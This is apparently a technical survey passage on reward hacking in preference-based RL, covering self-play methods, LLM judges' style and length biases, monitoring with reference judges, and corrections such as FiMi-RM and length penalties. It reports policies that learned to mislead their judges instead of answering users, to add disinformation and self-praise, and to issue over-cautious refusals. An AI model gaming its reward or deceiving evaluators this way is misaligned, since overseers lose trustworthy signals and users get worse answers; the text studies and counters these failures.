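Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A reward model gives the three answers nearly equal scores, but a policy that only maximises reward always gives the highest-scoring one. That is the brief answer if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and the detailed answer if it is slightly larger. These differences in group size change the equilibrium only slightly. With a KL penalty, the two policies differ much less, because nearly equal scores barely move the reward-maximising policy away from the reference.

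The method doesn't correct a style bias that judges share. If nearly everyone prefers the formatted copy of an answer, the preferences contain no cycle to resolve. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a single reward function explains the preferences, the equilibrium is the best policy for that reward. This holds even if the reward includes a preference for formatting.

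Judges' verdicts sometimes form cycles, though not often with better judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* had judges compare answers from sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts formed one on 21 to 23% in both cases. Answers drawn from one policy are probably even closer. But GPT-4 Turbo's overall win rates among 20 models contained no cycles, and position bias caused some of the cycles on single instructions.

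*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that in pairwise ranking, judges were more accurate when they reasoned before the verdict, but they also produced more cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under random preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But a single cycle among thousands of answers may have no practical effect on training.

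### Training against oneself

Swamy and colleagues prove that training a single policy is enough to find an equilibrium. Training two policies against each other takes more memory and is often unstable. Because one side's win is the other's loss, two copies that start out identical and learn by the same rule stay identical, so one policy can play both sides. In practice, their method compares outputs in a round robin and rewards each with its share of wins, so anyone who trains on round-robin win rates is already doing something close to this self-play.

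The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training. The latest policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling, as a rock-paper-scissors player might keep switching to whatever beats the last move. The guarantee also assumes that any mixture of allowed policies is itself allowed, which isn't generally true of a neural network of fixed size. The experiments used simulated control tasks and no language model.

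Munos and colleagues make the latest policy converge by changing its opponent. In their method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, made by averaging their log-probabilities. They prove that after T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

8 / (β² × (T + 1))

when wins are worth 1. With the penalty they used in their experiments, 0.008, this bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 steps, so the practical case rests on the experiments. Later methods, including *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), address the same kind of penalised game.

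Those experiments directly compare fixed and learning opponents. The team trained a small T5 model for 10,000 steps to summarise posts, with a learned preference model as the judge. The opponent was the starting model, the current policy, or a blend of the two. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the resulting summaries, using 2,000 samples for each pair of policies.

| Opponent in training | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over the policy trained against the starting model |
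|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 50% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 78.9% |
| Blend, 1/8 starting model | 98.2% | 83.7% |

The policies looked almost equally good against the starting model, because a win rate of 94% leaves little room for improvement. In direct comparison, the policy trained on its own answers clearly beat the one trained on a fixed opponent. The small model predicts this pattern. The blend did best, and it also won 59.2% of comparisons with the policy trained by pure self-play.

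Some of the extra progress was specific to the training judge. On that judge's measure, which includes the KL penalty, the self-play policy beat the fixed-opponent policy by 91.8% to 8.2% and a policy trained on an ordinary reward model by 74.1% to 25.9%. When PaLM 2 judged the second comparison, the self-play policy won 48.9%, nearly a tie. The reward-model policy had trained for a different judge, so it was bound to score worse with this one. Still, one would expect this pattern if continuing pressure moves a policy further toward one judge's preferences. The team used the same settings for all the preference-model methods, without tuning each one, and says the experiments were meant to illustrate the approach.

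Wins were worth at most 1 and the penalty was 0.008, so the scale ratio was 125. Training didn't collapse, which is another reason not to treat the limit of 12 in the small model as a practical threshold.

Saturation also appears outside preference training. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one model proposes search tasks and another solves them. When the proposer stayed fixed, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9. Training both together gave the best average score. However, a solver facing harder tasks needs to search better, whereas a model facing stronger opponents under a style-biased judge also needs to improve its presentation.

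### A model that judged its own arguments

In all of these cases, the judge stays the same while the policy learns. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), working at Google DeepMind, made the policy its own judge, so the opponents and the judge changed together. They wanted to know whether rewarding good arguments about moral dilemmas would improve a model's moral judgment.

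The training used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic solver checked that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties in a dilemma. The policy, a small Gemma 4 model, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism, giving 780 prompts. For each prompt it wrote eight answers, then compared all 28 pairs in both reading orders. If its preference flipped with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties turned the results into scores, so the reward was on a log-odds scale.

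The design included several of the usual protections. The team instructed the judge to ignore length, and to consider writing style only as far as its criteria required. A length penalty subtracted 0.30 for each standard deviation by which an answer exceeded its group's average length. The team used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and set the KL penalty to 0.02. Training went through the prompts twice, for a total of 48 steps.

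The judge was reasonably good at the start. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time when it gave a consistent verdict, compared with 80.4% for a much larger Gemma model. But it was inconsistent on a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the larger model.

Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, the policy's use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations. Most of this rise went along with the answers getting longer, since adjusting for length reduces it to 0.26 standard deviations. Sentences also became shorter, bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists, and words such as "because" and "though" became rarer. Within groups of answers to the same prompt, the reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature that changed consistently across the runs. The prompts also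 asked for a clear recommendation, which makes some of these words appropriate.

The answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty did work within each group: the judge strongly preferred longer answers, but the penalised reward slightly favoured shorter ones. However, the penalty depended only on an answer's length relative to its group, so answers of 700, 750 and 800 words would get the same penalties as answers of 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues explain that such a penalty cannot act on growth that all the answers share. They think the growth came partly from the new way of writing, since the rewarded words tended to appear in longer answers, and partly from applying the training signal only to the visible answer, not to the model's private reasoning.

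They then tested the model on moral questions from outside the training set:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

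The model had become more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment was no better. Its score on matching fables to their morals fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8), although that task is different from arguing about a dilemma. The model scored its own answers for indirectness and framing. When the larger Gemma model scored them, both changes were in the same direction, but the rate of accepting the user's framing was much higher, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced verdict flips more than training did, to 2.1%, so the gain in consistency did not require training.

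Training also made the model a less consistent judge of arguments, although its moral verdicts became more consistent. When the trained model compared the human-written arguments again, it failed to give a consistent verdict on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5% before training. Its accuracy was unchanged on the pairs that both versions could decide.

Two variants of the experiment, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the private reasoning, produced the same rise in the use of "must" and "should" and the same gain in consistency. Each setting had only one training run. No run used a fixed judge, so the experiment can't show whether self-judging caused these effects or whether any judge of argument quality would have produced them. People also didn't evaluate the policy's own arguments.

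### Competing for an audience

A policy can also win by changing what it claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for customers, voters and readers. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate, or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the two messages. One method trained the model on the majority's choice. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or stories for training and as many for testing.

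The method trains for a single pass on one set of comparisons, so the competitors don't improve from round to round. Even so, the trained models usually beat the models they started from, and in 18 of the 20 comparisons between the two, GPT-4o found more false or harmful content in the trained model's output.

| Model and task, with text feedback | Win rate over starting model | Problem | Before | After |
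|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen on the social media task, where the count rose from roughly 17 posts out of 1,024 before training to 49 after. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%. In sales, Llama produced about three more misleading pitches across the whole test set after training, which could easily be chance. The abstract also combines results from different models. Its 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported alongside it comes from Qwen with the simpler method.

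More misrepresentation did not always come with a higher win rate. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate in sales was only 50.08%.

El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's rate of 55.9%. In this case, the simulated audience was a good guide to people's choices, and both favored the trained model, which GPT-4o had found slightly less truthful.

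## Telling better answers from better-looking ones during training

A rising reward shows that the judge favors the answers more, whatever the reason. In the three-answer example, the average win rate and the KL divergence both kept rising smoothly after the share of good answers had peaked. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the general point that the reward and KL curves developers normally watch do not show such a decline, and that only an evaluation outside the training loop will.

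The KL curve is a weak warning sign for another reason. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a policy can adopt an easy-to-produce feature, such as a flattering tone, with very little effect on KL. If the reference policy opens one answer in ten with a compliment and the trained policy opens every answer with one, that change alone adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the KL, however long the answers are.

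In a round robin, the reward curve is flat because each comparison has one winner and one loser, which keeps the average share of wins at one half. The average is also fixed in a bracket of eight answers, which always produces seven wins. If the developer adds a length penalty, the average reward can change, but only because the penalty changes. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers with their win rate inside the group in some of their runs, so they tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

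### A second judge

The main warning sign is that the training judge's scores keep rising while a reference judge's scores stall or fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of medical prompts. Claude cost about 20 times as much, too much to grade every training answer but affordable at checkpoints.

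Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may simply be stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues instead rely on the scores diverging, since a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant and cannot make it fall. But the effect of a style bias grows as the policy uses more of the style. A reference judge that dislikes bullet points would mark down a policy that adds them, even if the content were improving. The team acknowledges that a reference judge whose errors change with the policy could produce the same pattern, so it also examined the answers, which had become more like templates.

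A reference judge may also share some of the training judge's style bias. Suppose that in the three-answer example, good plain answers win 70% of their comparisons under the reference judge, bad plain ones 30%, and bad styled ones 40%. Despite this bias, the win rate under the reference judge rises from 44% to a peak of 53% at a scale ratio of about 9, then falls to 43% at a ratio of 50. The share of good answers peaks only slightly earlier, at a ratio of 7.7. If the reference judge preferred bad styled answers to good plain ones, as the training judge does, the win rate would never fall.

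*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three judges from different companies. Every 25 steps, it took the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Because the measure covers only what the policy has just learned, it can reveal a problem while the average score still looks good.

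However, the panel graded with the same rubrics as the training judge. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when strong judges compared answers without any rubric, they preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts, even though it had been trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A reference judge therefore needs different instructions from the training judge, as well as a different underlying model.

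Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled ten answers from the policy, and compared the policy's log-probabilities for those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In four runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The signal can suggest when to stop training, but it cannot reveal faults in the rubric.

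### Length, formatting and what wins within a prompt

Length and formatting are very easy to track. Growth in length can be harmless, and seeing whether it later continues or reverses helps to interpret it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, answers kept getting longer throughout ordinary GRPO training, but with the length-aware reward they grew at first and then shrank.

The association between reward and style among answers to the same prompt gives earlier notice. Under group normalisation, the average of advantage times length within a group equals

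correlation of reward and length × standard deviation of length

and this product measures how hard the update pushes length up or down. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 40 words, it is 12 words per unit of step size. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average. Hard questions may get long answers and low rewards, so pooling the prompts could give a negative correlation even if the longer answer wins on every one of them.

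*Cliff* (2026) derives a similar result for answers that are simply right or wrong. GRPO lengthens answers only when the right ones are longer than the wrong ones, so the paper concludes that reward hacking on length does not occur. That conclusion depends on the reward being correctness. If the judge prefers padding, the winners are longer because they are padded, and GRPO still lengthens answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) plots the normalised difference in length between right and wrong answers as a 20-step moving average. With a pairwise judge, the developer can plot the same measure for winners and losers.

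The correlation between reward and styling can rise even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the reward is quality plus half of styling, and the two vary independently between answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.45. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 as answers become more alike, the correlation rises to 0.71. Later, as styling spreads to every answer and stops varying, the correlation falls toward zero. A low correlation late in training is therefore reassuring only if the average amount of styling has also stayed low.

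In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to find out how such signs develop. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four features each. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold.

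Six of the eight runs showed hacking. The table gives when the hacking began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did.

| Planted preference | Task | Early odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
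| Output format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that correlated with good answers began to increase rapidly earlier, probably because rewarding quality also reinforced them. This comes from only six runs, but it is a reason to watch those features first.

The format feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of whether the bonus was 0.3, 1.0 or in between. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this slow spread to the format being difficult for the model to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

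The damage could have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On a test of following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The team suspects that Arena-Hard's judge also favored the habits the models had learned.

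To catch shortcuts that nobody had listed in advance, Wang, Hao and colleagues also gave training logs to a language-model agent, which compared early answers with late ones, formed hypotheses about shortcuts and counted them. The agent had access to the total scores but not the planted bonus. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Because every run contained hacking, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

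### When the reference judge was fooled too

A second judge is useful only while the policy can't fool it. The clearest test is the March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. Their reference judge, a large open reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers in a public preference dataset on a scale of 0 to 9. The team then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these examples to reproduce the scores.

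Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly. Others reasoned first. The team had trained them to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then rewarded them for giving scores close to the reference judge's. The team used both kinds to train three small policies on other prompts from the same source, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges of every size, the reference scores eventually fell, though they fell later and from a higher peak when the judge was larger. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of four settings from 0.001 to 0.1. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

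A judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training did not predict whether it would stay reliable during that training. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
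| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The steep rise was another form of hacking. The team read answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. In all 100 examples the team inspected, it instead wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The judge's instructions already included a warning against manipulative answers, and more specific warnings did not help.

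The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers to different prompts. The same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The benchmark's style correction lowered that policy's creative-writing score only from 99.2% to 90.8%, so length-controlled win rates offer little protection against this kind of answer. The policies that started from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark.

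One plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Policies trained with judges that had not imitated it fooled only the training judge. But the policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the study doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have done better.

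A developer who looked only at scores would have thought these runs had succeeded. A late, sudden jump in the reference score is a reason to read the answers, and reading twenty would probably have been enough to reveal the problem here.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few hundred labels

Human or expert labels are too expensive to collect at every step, but a small set can show how far to trust a cheap judge. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes how to do this for win rates. The cheap judge compares the policy with a baseline on many prompts. People then label a random subset of these comparisons, which gives m(z), the probability that people prefer the policy's answer when the judge's signal is z. The corrected win rate is the average of m(z) over the comparisons that people didn't label.

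Suppose an automated judge prefers the policy's answer to the baseline's on 70% of 5,000 prompts, and people label 300 of them. People prefer the policy's answer in 65% of the labeled cases where the judge picked it, and in 30% of those where the judge picked the baseline's. The corrected win rate is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 54.5%, so most of the apparent lead disappears.

The correction removes the bias but adds little precision unless the judge agrees closely with people. In this example, the standard error is 2.7 points, only slightly below the 2.9 from the 300 labels alone. If people had agreed with the judge 90% of the time in both cases, the standard error would have been 1.8 points.

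If the judge reports a margin, Sood suggests fitting m(z) = σ(bz), so that swapping the two answers turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. The developer should fit b and estimate the win rate on separate sets of labelled comparisons. The error estimate should also include the uncertainty in b, which the developer can estimate by refitting with parts of the labelled set left out.

In Sood's data, GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 scored the same 480 labelled answers in place of human raters. The judge gave 61% of the answers the same score, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with GPT-5's. When its scores for two answers differed, though, it picked the one GPT-5 preferred 73.6% of the time. On 49 pairs that answered the same prompt, it tied on 23 and was right on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, so this is weak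 evidence about the close comparisons that matter between checkpoints.

A calibration also goes out of date as the policy changes. If the policy learns to add headings that the judge likes, a win under that judge is weaker evidence of a better answer than it was when people labelled the first batch. Sood warns that the calibration has to hold for new mixtures of prompts and styles, and suggests letting it depend on features such as length. Collecting fresh labels at later checkpoints is a more direct safeguard. Labels from experts who check the content are more useful than quick preferences.

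### A three-run sweep

Before a full run, a developer can make short runs at 0.25, 1 and 4 times the intended c/β and compare them on held-out prompts. The figures in this table are invented. They are calculated from the three-answer example with an intended c/β of 10, the partly biased reference judge described earlier, and lengths of 200 words for plain answers and 350 for styled ones.

| c/β | Training-judge win rate | Reference win rate | Average length |
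|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 44% | 230 words |
| A quarter of the plan | 52% | 49% | 245 words |
| As planned | 61% | 53% | 276 words |
| Four times the plan | 64% | 45% | 325 words |

Both win rates rise as the ratio goes from a quarter of the planned value to the full value, so the added pressure still improves the answers. At four times the planned value, the training judge's win rate rises another 3 points, but the reference win rate falls 8 points and the answers get much longer. The planned ratio is reasonable, and the developer has little to gain from going higher.

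If the reference win rate is highest at a quarter of the planned ratio, the developer should lower the ratio and repeat the sweep around the new value. If both win rates are still rising at four times the planned ratio, either the plan is too cautious or the two judges share a flaw, and human labels can show which. If the reference win rate falls at every setting, the developer needs to fix the judge first. There may be no safe setting, since the KL penalties tested by Liu and colleagues failed across a hundredfold range.

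How long the runs must be depends on how the developer changes the ratio. With group normalisation, changing c has no effect, so the developer has to change β, and runs that differ only in β start out almost alike. Under the idealised method with a step size of 1, the planned run (c = 1, β = 0.1) has an effective ratio of 4.1 after five steps, and the run with a quarter of the penalty has 4.8. After fifty steps, the ratios are 9.9 and 29. Where c does have an effect, quadrupling it quadruples the effective ratio from the first step.

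The test also needs enough prompts. With 500 independent comparisons per run, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points. This sample is enough to detect the 8-point fall in the table, but detecting the rise of nearly 5 points between the first two settings would take about 2,000 comparisons per run. Using the same prompts for every run usually reduces the standard error, but it doesn't remove chance differences between training runs.

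Some problems appear too late for a short run to reveal. A 100-step sweep would have reached the start of hacking in only two of the six runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues. In the study by Liu and colleagues, deceptive answers spread only after several hundred steps. The developer therefore has to keep checking with the reference judge and reading a sample of answers until the full run ends.

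## Reducing the style bias itself, and what can replace it

A lower scale ratio weakens the push towards quality along with the push towards style. In the three-answer example, no ratio raises the share of good plain answers above 47%, because bad styled answers win more often than good plain ones. Halving the judge's style bias in log-odds lowers the win rate of bad styled answers from 65% to 47%. At a ratio of 10, this raises the share of good answers from 46% to 79%, and removing the bias entirely raises it to 90%.

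Developers can correct for style bias in the reward model, its scores, the comparison or the total reward. Most of the methods below target length, which is the easiest feature to measure.

### Correcting the reward model

ODIN (2024) was an early method of this kind. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and the developer uses only the quality output to train the policy. ODIN separates the two using Pearson correlation with length, which captures only linear relationships. If scores rise with length and then level off, a linear correction removes too little per extra word from short answers and too much from long ones.

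Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model r. A small second network f sees only an answer's length and learns to predict r's score from it. The reward model then continues training with the loss

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) + | correlation between r and f(length) |

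The first term preserves the reward model's accuracy on preferences, and the second makes its scores harder to predict from length. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so f continues to fit whatever length bias remains. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly.

The correction lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-7B reward model from 80.7% to 73.6% on held-out pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on those where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.8%). Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, trained policies on them with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare those policies with the starting model.

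| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled win rate | Tokens | Gemma2-9B, length-controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58.6% | 254 | 57.4% | 267 |
| Length penalty | 57.7% | 227 | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 58.0% | 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 174 | 59.5% | 189 |

FiMi-RM made answers about 30% shorter with no sign of lower quality. The gains in win rate are less certain, because a win rate near 60% over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, not counting differences between training runs.

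Another approach adds counterfactual pairs to the reward model's training data and keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In these pairs, the unwanted feature cannot explain which answer wins. *RRM* (2025) pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts and records those answers as losers. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question then loses, which weakens the link between formatting and winning. Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained reward models on pairs that differ in one feature, like those in their tests, and reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

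*One Bias After Another* (2026) changes what the reward model computes without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from h. Subtracting the average h of short answers from the average h of long answers to the same prompts gives a direction v that represents length. With v scaled to length one, the method replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

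so the score no longer depends on anything the model encodes along v. If the model encodes thoroughness along the same direction, the method removes that too.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who cannot alter the reward model can still adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus as the average score of answers of about the same length, written r̄ here, and subtract it:

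corrected lead = r(y₁) − r(y₂) − ( r̄(length of y₁) − r̄(length of y₂) )

For example, answers of around 400 words might score 2.0 on average, and answers of around 200 words might score 1.2. If a 400-word answer scores 2.3 and a 200-word answer scores 1.9, the longer one leads by 0.4. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the longer answer with 0.3 and the shorter one with 0.7, so the shorter one then leads by 0.4.

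The full version computes the averages with a locally weighted regression, which gives more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, by an average of 3.11 points. It also improved length-controlled win rates after DPO in four combinations of policy and reward model. Huang and colleagues found that strongly biased reward models gained the most, and that the method also worked for markdown formatting and for GPT-4's pairwise verdicts.

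The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where that is false, it removes credit for useful detail.

It also mixes different prompts. Suppose that 100 extra words add 0.1 to the score among answers to the same prompt, but prompts that call for long answers also get higher scores. Across all prompts, 100 extra words might go with an extra 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 per 100 words would then penalize longer answers to the same prompt by 0.2 per 100 words, and training depends only on differences within a prompt.

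Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection when they tested both the calibration and the direction-removal method. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and had five reward models each pick the best. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers were pooled across prompts, but raised it slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen without it.

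| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Direction removed | Calibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
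| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration turned three of the reward models from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. Direction removal moved every correlation towards zero and improved the chosen answers for four of the five models. On school mathematics, calibration lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while direction removal raised DeBERTa's by 3.6 points and changed the other models' by at most 0.2.

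The comparison has some limits. Fein worked on both the test and *One Bias After Another*, and the team used the default calibration strength, although Huang and colleagues allow users to tune it. Most win rates are within two points of 50%. A simple remedy for the overcorrection is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

The same idea works for a judge that reports probabilities. If padding adds 0.49 to an answer's log-odds, the developer subtracts 0.49 when an answer is longer by as much as the padding. The padded copy's 62% then becomes 50%, and the expanded version's 75% becomes 65%, so the judge still rewards useful detail.

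### Changing the comparison or the total reward

If two answers are about equally long, length bias can hardly affect which one wins. The training method SERL therefore uses only pairs of similar length. Under the earlier estimate that 30% more words add 0.49 to the log-odds, a 5% difference in length adds about 0.09, so the longer answer wins 52% of the time, compared with 62% for a 30% difference.

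A length filter can discard most pairs. If the logarithm of answer length has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a group of eight answers, only about five of the 28 pairs will have lengths within 10% of each other. Some answers may not appear in any remaining pair. The filter also removes most comparisons between a brief answer and a properly detailed one, and it does not address biases related to headings or tone.

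Alternatively, the developer can keep every pair and pay more for short winners, for instance by setting the reward for a win to

c × (length of the loser / length of the winner)

A padded copy that is 30% longer than the short original beats it 62% of the time and receives c/1.3 per win, for an average of 0.48c. The original wins 38% of the time and receives 1.3c per win, for an average of 0.49c, so padding no longer increases the average reward. An expanded version as long as the padded copy beats the original 75% of the time and averages 0.58c, against 0.33c for the original, so it still has a clear advantage. The rule works this well in both cases only because it happens to match the size of this judge's bias. For a more biased judge, the rule would have to raise the length ratio to a higher power.

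The simplest correction is a length penalty on the total reward:

reward − λ × number of words

The measured bias gives a range for λ. If a 200-word original is expanded to 260 words, padding raises the win probability against the original by 0.12 and useful detail raises it by 0.25. Padding no longer raises the net reward when λ exceeds 0.12c/60, or 0.002c per word, and useful detail no longer does when λ exceeds 0.25c/60, or about 0.004c. The range is narrow, and its position depends on the prompt. A constant λ also doesn't account for the bend that Zhao and colleagues found, so a penalty that suits short answers may be too large for long ones.

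A length penalty can leave other kinds of reward hacking in place. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested a length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining reward hacking consisted of over-cautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage.

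### When a length penalty made answers less accurate

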